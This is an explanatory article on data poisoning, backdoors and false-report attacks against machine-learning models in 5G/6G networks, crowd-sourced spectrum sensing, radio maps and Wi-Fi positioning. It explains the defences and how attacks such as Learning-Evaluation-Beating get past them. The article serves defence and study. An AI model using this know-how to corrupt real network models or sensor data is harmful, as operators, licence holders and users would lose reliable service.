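# Data poisoning of AI models in 5G and 6G wireless networks, and the risks of crowd-sourced and public training data

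## How wireless networks learn from data, and how that data can be corrupted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Mobile networks are a growing target. The standards for the fifth generation (5G) already provide for machine-learning models that save power, balance traffic and follow moving phones, and planners of the sixth generation (6G) want such models throughout the network. Much of the training data comes from phones, sensors, research groups and companies outside the network operator's control.

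### The parts of a mobile network

A device that connects to a mobile network, usually a phone but sometimes a car or an electricity meter, is called user equipment (UE). It exchanges radio signals with a base station, a set of antennas and computers that serves one or more areas called cells. The base stations together form the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, which verifies subscribers' identities, sets up connections and carries traffic to and from the internet. The core's Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) trains models and sends their predictions to other parts of the network.

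Operators have traditionally bought a base station from a single vendor. Open RAN, or O-RAN, splits the base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit and a central unit. Open interfaces connect these units so that different companies can supply them. O-RAN also adds a controller that can run third-party software.

All of these parts produce data. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of O-RAN data, traces it from the antenna upwards. The rawest data are I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record a radio signal's amplitude and phase over time. Because they preserve the full signal, they are bulky and privacy-sensitive, so base stations often process them locally. Phones and base stations compute standard measurements from the signal, such as received power and the share of data blocks that arrive damaged. The base station's units then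 summarise these measurements over a time window, for one phone or a whole cell, and report the results to the network's controllers as performance measurements, or KPIs. Longer histories of counters, alarms and settings go to the operator's management system. Each step makes the data easier to transmit but harder to check, since an average for a cell does not show which phone supplied an abnormal value.

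### What the models do, and what they learn from

3GPP, the partnership that writes the mobile standards, has added tasks for learned models over successive releases. According to *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025), Release 18 specified data collection and signalling for energy saving, load balancing and mobility, including decisions to hand a moving phone from one cell to the next. Release 19 added resource sharing among network slices (virtual networks that run on the same equipment) and the reshaping of a cell's coverage. On the radio link, Release 19 supports models that predict the state of the channel between phone and base station, choose the direction of a radio beam, or locate a phone. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) dates the completion of that core work to 2025, with conformance work on devices continuing through 2026.

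Other models analyze radio signals. In the United States, commercial systems that share the 3550–3700 MHz band must vacate it when sensors detect a radar signal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021) studied a deep-learning model that detects these radar signals and a classifier that authenticates a phone by the characteristics of its radio signal.

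The most obvious source of training data is the network itself. Phones report the signal strengths they measure, and base stations report their load and errors. Operators usually train models on these accumulated reports in the management system, because it collects data from the whole network. The operator may have no instrument of its own where a phone is, so it has to trust much of what the phone reports.

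Where no suitable equipment is nearby, an operator or regulator can ask volunteers with phones or cheap receivers to send in readings. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out that dataset makers often invite outsiders to contribute data in this way, whereas ordinary computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away from a system.

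Simulated data is safer, up to a point. 3GPP's Technical Report 38.843 gives guidelines for generating data for the radio-link tasks, so a research group can build a training set without using a live network. But *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) measured how far channel data shifts from one simulator to another, and argued from this that models need fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set that resembles the place of use. If that smaller set is collected in the field, it raises the same problem of trust as other field data. Bui, Trinh and Kim (2025), in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, discuss newer sources of artificial data: digital twins, which are continuously updated software copies of a physical system, and diffusion models, which can generate synthetic channel data. They warn of a loop in which a compromised generator feeds poisoned samples to other models, and those models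 in turn degrade the generator's next round of training.

Groups that can neither record nor simulate enough data can download public datasets, and then they depend on nobody having changed the files.

Federated learning keeps the raw data where it is. Each participant, such as a phone or a base station, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a server, which merges the updates and returns a new model. In *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023) compare this with central training, where every device uploads its data, and with a peer-to-peer form, where devices merge one another's models without a server. In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) argue that 6G will need the peer-to-peer form, partly because operators, vendors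 and tenants have business and legal reasons to keep their data separate. Keeping data private also means that nobody else can inspect the data behind an update. Goldblum and colleagues describe a hostile participant as having complete control over its own data, labels and updates, but holding only a small share of the total data and not knowing what the others hold.

A developer can also skip most of the training by starting from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on broad data. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) notes that O-RAN models may come from outside vendors, either ready to run or ready for fine-tuning. The model's behavior then depends on training data the buyer may never have seen.

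### Poisoning, evasion and false live inputs

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes poisoning from evasion by when the attack happens. Poisoning takes place during training. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters one of its inputs so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice.

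Networks are also vulnerable to false live inputs, which the literature often classes as poisoning. Suppose a phone reports a weak signal when its signal is strong, and the controller moves it to another cell. The model is uncorrupted and responds correctly to the figure it received, but that figure is false. Mayhoub and colleagues call the injection of false measurements into a running control loop "KPM poisoning" (KPM is O-RAN's name for such measurements) and list the poisoning of training data separately. In the strict sense, poisoning refers to the corruption of training, so the phone's false report would not qualify.

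The difference matters most for repair. Evasion and false live inputs lose their direct effect once the attacker stops sending them, but the effect of poisoning persists. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns a bias from exaggerated interference reports in its training set and keeps that bias for as long as it is in service. False live inputs can also become poison, with no further effort from the attacker, if the network stores the reports and later retrains on them.

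The real poisoning incidents that NIST records involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware-analysis service VirusTotal. All three were continually retrained on data that outsiders sent. None was a telecom system, and NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

### What attackers want, and what they can alter

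Some attackers only want the model to perform badly. They might make a traffic forecaster wrong everywhere, or make a beam predictor keep pointing the antenna the wrong way. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and it is also called indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning. It is the easiest kind to notice because it lowers the usual accuracy figures.

A targeted attack is designed to make a model fail only on chosen inputs. For example, a poisoned spectrum detector might miss one transmitter but recognise all the others. Its average accuracy would hardly change, so an operator who monitors only that average would not notice the attack.

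A backdoor, or Trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and have a label of the attacker's choice, so the model learns a strong link between the two. The attacker must then put the trigger into a live input to activate the backdoor. This second step can be comparatively easy in radio, since anybody within range can transmit.

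Poisoning attacks also differ in which part of a training example the attacker can change. In supervised learning, an example has features (such as a stretch of I/Q samples) and a label (such as "radar present"). A label-flipping attack gives an unaltered recording the wrong label, while an attack on the features changes the recording itself. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, classify most backdoor attacks as changing both.

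In a clean-label attack, the features change but the label stays correct. NIST regards this as a realistic threat because the labels often come from someone other than the attacker. In radio, for example, a person who transmits while an operator is recording training data changes the features, and the operator's own staff or software then supplies the label. A clean-label backdoor typically needs more poisoned examples than one with incorrect labels.

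All of this is data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker directly corrupts the model's parameters or the updates sent to a shared model. A hostile participant in federated learning can do either, by following the training procedure on false data or by sending an update that no real dataset would have produced.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. White-box experiments are useful for testing a defence against the worst case, while NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

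An attacker without full knowledge commonly trains a substitute, or surrogate, model and designs the poison against it, hoping the poison will also work on the target model. NIST discusses this method under grey-box attacks, whereas Cinà and colleagues count it as black-box, so the label alone doesn't reliably show how much attacker knowledge an experiment assumed.

Building a surrogate model is harder over the air than it is for images. Sagduyu and colleagues point out that an attacker's antenna is in a different place from the victim's, so it receives a different version of the same signal. The attacker also has to infer the victim's outputs from what the network does next, and cannot edit the victim's data, only add transmissions to what is already on the air. A compromised device or base station that submits reports as a member of the network avoids several of these limits, so an attack's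 apparent strength depends heavily on where the experimenters place the attacker.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Most of these attacks share one mathematical form. Cinà and colleagues write the case of general damage as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta)$$

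The lower line describes the victim's training. $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the set of poisoned examples, and $\cup$ combines them. $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which grows as the model's answers get further from the labels. Like any developer, the victim looks for the parameters that minimize this loss, and the result is $\theta^{\star}$.

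The upper line describes the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ to the poisoned examples that makes the error $L$ largest. $L$ is the finished model's error on $\mathcal{V}$, a set of clean examples not used in training. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, for instance those too small to attract attention.

The problem is hard because $\theta^{\star}$ depends on $\delta$. To judge a candidate poison, the attacker has to work out which model the victim would end up with, which in principle means training a model for every candidate. Workable methods exist for simple models, but deep networks require so much computation that researchers rely on approximations. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still thought it unclear whether general-damage attacks could seriously subvert deep networks in practical settings. Many attackers would skip the optimisation, since they can instead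 flip labels, stamp a fixed trigger on some recordings or send extreme values.

For a targeted attack the upper line becomes

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star}) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star})$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the target examples with the labels that the attacker would like them to receive. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second pulls it towards the chosen mistake. With the trigger added to the examples in $\mathcal{V}_t$, the same expression describes a backdoor. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) applies the two-level form to regression, where a model predicts a quantity, as a traffic forecaster does. It gives the attacker a fixed budget of poisoned points and considers how easily a defender could detect them.

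### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues class rates up to 10% as small and rates up to 30% as medium. The poisoning rate can differ from the share of participants who are hostile, because a tenth of the sensors may supply half of the readings or almost none.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It should exclude inputs for which the attacker's answer is also the correct one. It should be reported with clean accuracy, the share of untouched inputs that the model gets right, because a backdoor that badly damages the model's overall performance will soon be noticed.

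Errors in models that predict quantities are usually measured as the average absolute or squared difference between forecast and outcome. Detectors are judged by their missed detections (the model fails to report a signal that is present) and false alarms (it reports a signal that is absent). All of these figures mean little without the same figure for an unpoisoned model. If a clean classifier already confuses 8% of the targeted signals in the way the attacker wants, an attack success rate of 10% is an increase of only 2 percentage points.

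### A worked example: the mean and the median

Imagine a controller that saves power by switching a cell off when the average reported load is below 25, in whatever unit the network uses. It receives 100 reports. Of these, 95 are honest and say 20, while 5 are false and say 140. The mean is

$$\frac{95 \times 20 + 5 \times 140}{100} = \frac{1900 + 700}{100} = 26$$

and the cell stays on, wasting power. The median is the middle value when the reports stand in order. With 100 reports it lies halfway between the 50th and the 51st, and both of those are 20. A controller that used the median would switch the cell off, as it should.

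Since the switching rule is fixed, these are false live inputs. The same arithmetic applies to poisoning if the network stores the reports and uses them to train a very simple model that learns a single number $\theta$ for the cell's usual load. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 26, if the training loss is the squared error, and the median, 20, if it is the absolute error. Whether the attack works at this 5% poisoning rate therefore depends on the loss the victim chooses.

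The attacker's half of the problem is easy to solve for the mean. Five false reports of size $v$ give a mean of $19 + 0.05v$, which reaches 25 or more when $v$ is at least 120. A lone attacker would have to report 520, which is obviously implausible. If the controller rejected every report above 100, five false reports could raise the mean only to 24, and the attacker would need seven. The median does not move until half of the reports are false.

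Because of that resistance, Perin and colleagues list the median and the trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging) among the ways to limit corrupted updates in federated learning. But suppose the five reports of 140 were true and came from a corner of the cell where people were streaming a football match. The real average would then be 26 and the cell should stay on, but a decision based on the median would switch it off. The median discounts unusual values whether they are true or false, and true but unusual values are common in wireless networks because load and signal strength vary from street to street.

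## False reports in crowd-sourced spectrum sensing and radio maps

Networks that share radio spectrum have to combine reports of whether a channel is in use, and some of these reports may be false. Licence holders such as television broadcasters do not transmit on every channel in every place. Regulators can let other devices use the idle channels, provided that these devices keep off a channel while its licence holder is transmitting. The literature calls the licence holders primary users and the other devices secondary users.

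*Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes how devices that borrow licensed spectrum find a free channel. Each device listens to the channel, usually by energy detection, in which it adds up the squared strength of the samples it receives and treats the channel as busy if the total exceeds a threshold. This method requires no knowledge of the licence holder's signal, but it cannot distinguish a weak signal from noise, and a device behind a building may receive almost nothing from a transmitter that a nearby device receives clearly. In cooperative spectrum sensing, many devices therefore send either a one-bit verdict or the measured energy to a fusion centre, which combines the reports and announces whether the channel is free.

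In spectrum sensing data falsification, an attacker sends false reports to the fusion centre. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two motives. A vandal reports a busy channel as free so that other devices transmit over the licence holder and cause interference, which may also make licence holders less willing to share. A selfish user reports a free channel as busy so that others wait or move elsewhere, leaving the channel to the selfish user. One attacker can do both at different times.

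Ordinary security measures offer limited protection because the attacker is a member of the network. A digital signature proves which sensor sent a report but not that the report is true. The licence holder's system exchanges no messages with the borrowers, so the fusion centre cannot use it to check the reports afterwards. Honest sensors also make mistakes when they are in a radio shadow or a noisy spot, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these mistakes help attackers hide.

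### How many hostile sensors it takes

Suppose nine honest sensors each send a one-bit verdict, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the fusion centre follows the majority, it is right whenever at least five sensors are right:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{9-k} \approx 0.999$$

If one of the nine sensors always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is still right 99.5% of the time. With two such sensors the figure falls to 97.4%, and with three to 88.6%. With four, the majority is right only when all five honest sensors are right at once, which has a probability of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, much lower than the 0.9 for a single honest sensor.

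A sensor could vote wrong every time only if it had the correct answer. A more realistic hostile sensor takes its own reading, which is right 90% of the time, and reports the opposite. With four of these sensors among the voters, the majority is right about 71% of the time.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) worked out the general case in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*. Under their assumptions, the best fusion rule is "K out of N", which declares the channel busy if at least $K$ of the $N$ sensors report it busy. A majority vote is one example, and the best $K$ depends on how accurate the sensors are and how often the channel is busy. Let $P_d$ be the probability that a sensor finds a busy channel busy, and $P_f$ the probability that it finds a free channel busy. A fraction $\alpha$ of the sensors is Byzantine. Such a sensor turns a "free" finding into a "busy" report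 with probability $P_{1,0}$, and a "busy" finding into a "free" report with probability $P_{0,1}$.

What matters to the fusion centre is how much likelier a "busy" report is when the channel really is busy. If $\pi_{1,1}$ is the probability of a "busy" report on a busy channel and $\pi_{1,0}$ the same probability on a free one, their formulas simplify to

$$\pi_{1,1} - \pi_{1,0} = (P_d - P_f)\,\bigl[\,1 - \alpha\,(P_{1,0} + P_{0,1})\,\bigr]$$

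When this difference is zero, the reports carry no information, and the fusion centre can only guess from how often the channel is usually busy. Kailkhura and colleagues call such a fusion centre "blind". The difference reaches zero when $\alpha = 1/(P_{1,0} + P_{0,1})$. Since neither probability can exceed 1, at least half the sensors must be Byzantine, and exactly half is enough only if they reverse every finding. In the nine-sensor example, where $\alpha$ is 4/9, $P_d$ is 0.9 and $P_f$ is 0.1, the difference falls from 0.8 to about 0.09.

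Attackers who control more than half of the sensors do best by reversing only some of their findings, because if they reversed all of them, a fusion centre that knew their share could invert the reports. With 60% of the sensors, they would reverse five findings in six, which again makes the difference exactly zero.

The most damaging false report also depends on how often the channel is busy. Kailkhura and colleagues looked for the false reports that make the average report wrong most often when the attackers do not know $K$. With the sensors in the example, attackers do the most damage by reversing every report if the channel is busy between 10% and 90% of the time. Above 90%, they do the most damage by reporting busy periods as free and otherwise telling the truth. Below 10%, they do so by reporting free periods as busy and otherwise telling the truth.

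The proof assumes that sensors are equally good and make independent errors, that one-bit reports arrive without errors, and that each Byzantine sensor acts alone on its own reading. It also assumes that the fusion centre knows what share of the sensors are Byzantine, but not which ones. Real sensors in the same radio shadow make the same mistake. Attackers can also share their readings, and later work on learned attacks cites a proof that cooperating attackers can blind the fusion centre with less than half of the sensors. Even when there are too few attackers to blind the fusion centre, the network needs many sensors to be safe, and a network of nine is too small. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites a result that errors shrink exponentially as sensors are added, if and only if fewer than half are Byzantine.

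*Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of error-free reporting links and also considers moving devices and panels that steer radio reflections. In its analysis and simulations, the damage still depended mainly on the share of Byzantine sensors, and the attackers could choose the best strategy without knowing the channel state or the fusion rule. Keeping the rule secret is therefore a weak defence against this kind of attack.

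### Attackers who learn to imitate the fusion centre

Fusion centres usually have additional defences, such as tests that discard unusual sensors. *When Attackers Meet AI* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents Learning-Evaluation-Beating, an attack designed to get past these defences. The attacker controls some of the sensors and hears the fusion centre's announcements, but does not see the other sensors' reports or know the fusion rule or the defences.

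In the learning step, the attacker trains six small surrogate models of the fusion centre to predict its announced decision from the readings of the attacker's own sensors, and updates them after every announcement. In the evaluation step, the attacker checks how often each surrogate has been right. If none has reached 85%, the attacker sends its sensors' true readings and waits. Otherwise, it moves to the beating step, where it looks for the smallest change to its own readings that reverses the best surrogate's prediction, and sends the altered readings.

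Luo and colleagues placed 20 cheap television receivers in and around a campus building and recorded 22 TV channels for 100 hours, with one report every 30 seconds. The fusion centre combined the measured energies with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns how to weigh its inputs. They trained the classifier and eight defences on the first five hours of recordings and the true status of the local channels, then ran the attack on the remaining hours. The surrogate models stabilised after about 500 reports, a little over four hours.

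With 8 of the 20 sensors hostile, 71–90% of the attempted attacks succeeded, depending on the defence. Because the attacker sometimes waited, the more telling figure is the share of all time slots in which an attack produced a wrong decision, which was 45–80%. This share rose steeply with the number of hostile sensors:

| Defence | 2 hostile (10%) | 5 hostile (25%) | 8 hostile (40%) | 10 hostile (50%) |
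|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scores | 6% | 29% | 45% | 60% |
| Outlier factors | 8% | 24% | 65% | 72% |
| Distance to other sensors' histories | 11% | 44% | 80% | 86% |
| Average of all eight defences | 8% | 34% | 63% | 72% |

Location also mattered. Five hostile sensors outdoors disrupted 43% of the slots on average, compared with 17% for five indoors. The number of hostile sensors is therefore a rough guide to disruption when the fusion centre gives some sensors more weight than others.

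Luo and colleagues expected a plain majority vote to resist the attack better, since eight sensors cannot outvote twelve, but they chose the support vector machine because majority voting performs poorly in normal use. They also tested older attacks on a fusion centre with no additional defence. One whose sensors coordinated but did not learn disrupted 84% of the slots, almost as much as the learned attack's 85%. Learning did raise the success rate of each attempt from 84% to 95%.

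### Why outlier tests and reputation scores fall short

An outlier test discards a sensor whose reports differ too much from the rest. It catches crude false reports, but Learning-Evaluation-Beating makes the smallest change that should succeed and keeps it within a plausible range. Honest readings also vary widely. In a public dataset that Luo and colleagues examined, the strength of one TV channel ranged from −45 to −100 dBm across 5,282 places in Atlanta (dBm is a logarithmic scale of power, and values closer to zero here mean a stronger signal). Their own recordings changed from one 20-hour period to the next. A test strict enough to catch small false changes would discard many honest sensors, and limits set during the first few hours soon become outdated.

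A reputation, or trust, defence scores each sensor on its record and gives less weight to reports from low-scoring sensors. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes an early example from 2008, a weighted sequential test. The fusion centre adds up sensor reports one by one, giving some less weight, until the evidence is strong enough to decide between "busy" and "free".

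The fusion centre rarely learns whether a channel is really in use, so most schemes score sensors on how well they agree with the centre's own announcements. Hostile sensors can earn a good score by reporting honestly between attacks. Luo and colleagues note that they can even outscore honest sensors, because the attacker can pool their readings and correct their random errors. When an attack then succeeds, the honest sensors that disagreed with the wrong announcement have their scores lowered. Trust scores were still the best of the eight defences against eight hostile sensors, but they left 45% of the slots disrupted.

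*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) explains that the best rule for weighing sensor reports requires the fusion centre to know which sensors are Byzantine and how often they reverse their findings. Since the fusion centre does not know the attackers' strategy, the paper models the problem as a game in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The fusion centre also decides jointly over several time slots or frequencies, which gives it more reports by which to judge each sensor.

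Luo and colleagues tried to limit the influence of any small group of sensors, whether or not its members look suspicious. Their defence estimates how often a group could reverse the decision by changing only its own reports. If that rate exceeds a cap, the fusion centre reduces the group's weight. The cap is lower for groups whose signal strengths no longer follow the pattern seen in training. Added to trust scores, the defence cut the share of slots disrupted from 45% to 9.5% with eight hostile sensors, and from 6% to 1.3% with two. With no attackers, it raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.2% to 0.8%.

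Twenty sensors form about a million possible groups, but checking only the 6,195 groups of up to four sensors gave nearly all of the benefit. This is the most promising result among the reputation and outlier defences, though the test used the original attack, not one redesigned to get around the four-sensor limit. The defence also gives less weight to an honest sensor whose surroundings have changed, for instance because of a new building.

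### When a false report becomes training data

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the attack began after training ended, so the hostile sensors' reports were false live inputs. They would have poisoned the training data only if the fusion centre had stored them and retrained on them. Signal drift is a reason to retrain, but each stored report needs a label. Without an independent record of when the licence holder transmitted, the obvious labels are the fusion centre's own past decisions, and at least 45% of those would have been wrong in this experiment. Even without retraining, the damage persists in the reputation scores, because the fusion centre updates them from the same reports.

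Some systems exist mainly to store reports. Participants in the ElectroSense platform run small radio receivers, often Raspberry Pi computers with software-defined radios, that scan the spectrum and send in the power found in each segment. The platform can use the data to find free bands, detect illegal transmissions or classify signals. If the operators publish the recordings as a dataset, it will include any false ones.

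In *CyberSpec*, Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022) built seven attacks that falsify these sensors' readings. One keeps sending an old reading of a spectrum segment, which hides any transmission that starts later. Others swap the readings of two segments, copy a busy segment over an empty one, or add noise. Because honest spectrum readings vary so much, the defence monitors the device instead of the readings. CyberSpec records how the sensor's software uses memory, files, processor time and the network, and learns the normal pattern of use. Replacing readings takes extra computation, which changes that pattern.

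On nine Raspberry Pis connected to ElectroSense, the method detected five of the seven attacks almost perfectly. On most devices left out of training, it still detected 70–80% of the activity of those five attacks, with no false alarms. Detection on unseen devices matters in a crowd-sourced network because new sensors keep joining and nobody can record a clean fingerprint of each.

Device fingerprints are suited to detecting sensors that malware has taken over without the owner's knowledge. A dishonest owner is harder to catch, because wrapping the antenna in foil or placing a small transmitter beside it falsifies the reading while the software runs normally. An owner with full control of the computer could also falsify the behaviour record.

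### False measurements in a radio map

A radio map gives the signal strength, or another property of the channel, at each location. Operators use these maps to plan coverage and manage interference. They once relied on engineers who drove around taking measurements with test equipment, and now also collect measurements from customers' phones. A learned model estimates the values for places without measurements. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Learning-Based Radio Map Construction*, warn that altering a small subset of the measurements can hide a coverage hole or create a false hotspot. This is data poisoning in the strict sense, because the altered measurements remain in the map and train the model.

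The number of measurements an attacker needs depends on how many honest ones there are nearby. Suppose an operator treats any map square below −110 dBm as a coverage hole, and one such square has two honest readings, both −118 dBm. If an attacker adds three readings of −90 dBm, the mean becomes −101.2 dBm and the median −90 dBm, so the operator would miss the hole using either one. If the whole city has 100,000 readings, the poisoning rate is 0.003%. The median protected the cell controller against 5 false reports in 100, but it fails here because the attacker contributed most of the readings in that square.

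The usual accuracy figure, root-mean-square error, would not reveal a large error in one square. If a map of 10,000 squares has a root-mean-square error of 6 dB, adding one square with an error of 28 dB raises that figure to only 6.01 dB.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose that a study of radio-map attacks should state what fraction of the measurements the attacker controls, how long the attack lasts, how far each value may change, and whether the attacker knows the model. They also propose that it report the map's error with and without the attack, the increase in violations of physical law, and the attack's success rate for a specific coverage decision, such as whether the operator still recognises the hole. For the hidden hole, the study should give the fraction of measurements the attacker controls in the neighbourhood as well as in the city. Otherwise, the attack will look far easier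 to carry out and far harder to detect than it is in a well-measured street.

Checks against propagation physics are attractive because an attacker cannot change how radio waves travel. For a map that contains only signal power, Wang and colleagues propose a power budget. At each location $i$, the check computes

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \hat{p}_i - p_{\mathrm{tx}}\, g_i^{\max}\bigr)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the power on the map, $p_{\mathrm{tx}}$ the transmitter's power and $g_i^{\max}$ the largest share of it that could plausibly arrive there. Any positive result means that the map contains more power than the transmitter could have delivered.

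This check can expose a crude false hotspot but is unlikely to expose a hidden hole. With 60 dBm of radiated power at 3.5 GHz, a simple antenna 500 metres away would receive about −37 dBm in open space. The false readings of −90 dBm are 53 dB below that limit, which is ordinary for a street with buildings in the way. A stricter rule, such as requiring power to fall steadily with distance, would reject honest data because reflections make real signals rise and fall.

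The tutorial's second check for such maps compares the map with calibrated measurements, which works if those measurements are trustworthy. If they come from the same crowd as the training data, a map that reproduces the false readings will score well. Wang and colleagues say that standardised, validated detectors for power-only maps do not yet exist. A few trusted measurements at places where a wrong coverage decision would have serious consequences may be more useful than a general physical test.

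### Wi-Fi fingerprints and moved positions

Indoors, where satellite positioning works badly, a phone can find its position from Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi fingerprint is a list of the access points a phone can hear, with the signal strength of each. The radio map is a database of fingerprints and their locations, and the phone takes its position from the stored fingerprint that best matches its own. Yi, Wen and colleagues (2023) note in *Multimodal Indoor Localization Using Crowdsourced Radio Maps* that crowd-sourced databases are inaccurate and leave many places uncovered even when every contributor is honest.

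A single false entry can make a positioning system report the wrong location. Suppose a phone at a building's entrance measures three access points at −52, −68 and −60 dBm. The stored fingerprint for the entrance is −50, −70 and −60, and the one for a laboratory upstairs is −70, −50 and −60. The sum of squared differences is 8 for the entrance and 648 for the laboratory, so the system places the phone at the entrance. An attacker then takes a reading at the entrance, −52, −69 and −60, and uploads it with the laboratory's location. Its squared difference from the phone's reading is only 1, so the system now places the phone in the laboratory. Misleading a system that uses several of the closest matches would require more false entries, but areas with sparse coverage may have few honest entries to outnumber.

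Yi and colleagues trained a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty along with the position, so that entries it cannot fit have less effect on training. They designed this for unintentional errors. Contradictory entries would raise the estimated uncertainty, but an attacker could avoid this by uploading many consistent false entries for a place with little other data.

*Secure Crowdsourced Indoor Positioning Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of security in crowd-sourced Wi-Fi positioning, and it identified three attacks and countermeasures to them. Much of the other work protects the live measurement and assumes that the stored database is sound. An attacker needs only a transmitter to falsify the live measurement. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) cites openly available software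 that broadcasts false Wi-Fi beacons to manipulate a smartphone's calculated position.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2019) counter this by giving each access point a weighted vote on every possible location, so that one wildly wrong signal can't dominate the sum of differences. In simulations based on real measurements, the voting system was more accurate than earlier systems, both with and without an attack.

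*Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points* (Shifat, Ela and Jahan, 2025) presents a system that compares live signal readings with those stored in the database. The system flags an access point if its signal varies too much at one location or if its average has moved away from the stored value, then uses the unflagged access points to estimate what the flagged reading should have been. The researchers used a public dataset to simulate attacks by 10–50% of the access points. Detection accuracy stayed above 95%, and the correction worked with up to about 60% of access points malicious. A constant shift in signal strength was the hardest attack to detect, and the system missed it in nearly 10% of cases.

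The repair can survive a hostile majority, despite the limit of one half, because the system has a clean database showing what honest signals look like, which Kailkhura and colleagues' fusion centre lacks. Somebody is assumed to have built this database by visiting every location with reliable phones. Crowd-sourcing it would remove the advantage, because a poisoned entry would make honest access points look hostile. The system also writes its repairs into the stored database and retrains, so a wrong detection affects the stored data and the retrained model as well as the live position.

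### Fake identities

The figures in this section are shares of sensors or measurements, not of people. One person with many false identities, known as a Sybil attacker, can reach any share if identities are easy to create. Ten fake sensors would outvote all nine honest ones in the earlier example, and reputation scores help little if the attacker can replace a discredited sensor with a new one. The same problem arises in federated learning.

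Researchers have tested similar attacks on crowd-sourced road maps. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) examined Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. The researchers could create false road events and false traffic jams, which can make the app reroute a driver. They attribute this to the lack of a reliable way to authenticate what users report, including their GPS position.

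A mobile operator can limit fake identities more easily than an app can, because the core network already verifies each subscriber. If the operator accepts measurements only from verified subscribers and limits how many each may contribute per map square, the attacker in the coverage example would need three subscriptions instead of one phone. Buying them would still be cheap for a single square, though expensive for a whole city. Verifying the subscriber also doesn't establish where the phone was, so the operator would have to check the claimed position separately, for instance by comparing it with the cells that received the phone's signal.

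## Hidden triggers in classifiers of radio signals

The false reports in spectrum sensing and radio maps were mostly single numbers, such as the signal strength at one place. Other wireless models train on recordings of the radio signal itself, where a person is unlikely to notice a small change. Much of the research on backdoors in these models concerns modulation classification.

### Modulation classification and its shared datasets

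A radio transmitter sends bits by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a wave, following a scheme called its modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two phases, one for each value of a bit. 8PSK uses eight phases, so each symbol carries three bits, and QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase, so each symbol carries four. A modulation classifier identifies the modulation from the received signal. Regulators can use one to identify a source of interference, and armed forces can use one on an enemy's signals. A network could also use one as a simple security check that admits only signals with a permitted modulation.

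The classifier's input is a short run of I/Q samples. Each sample is a point on a plane whose distance from the origin is the signal's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. Without noise, 8PSK symbols fall on eight spots around a circle. Noise spreads these spots out until they overlap. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is measured in decibels. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the signal.

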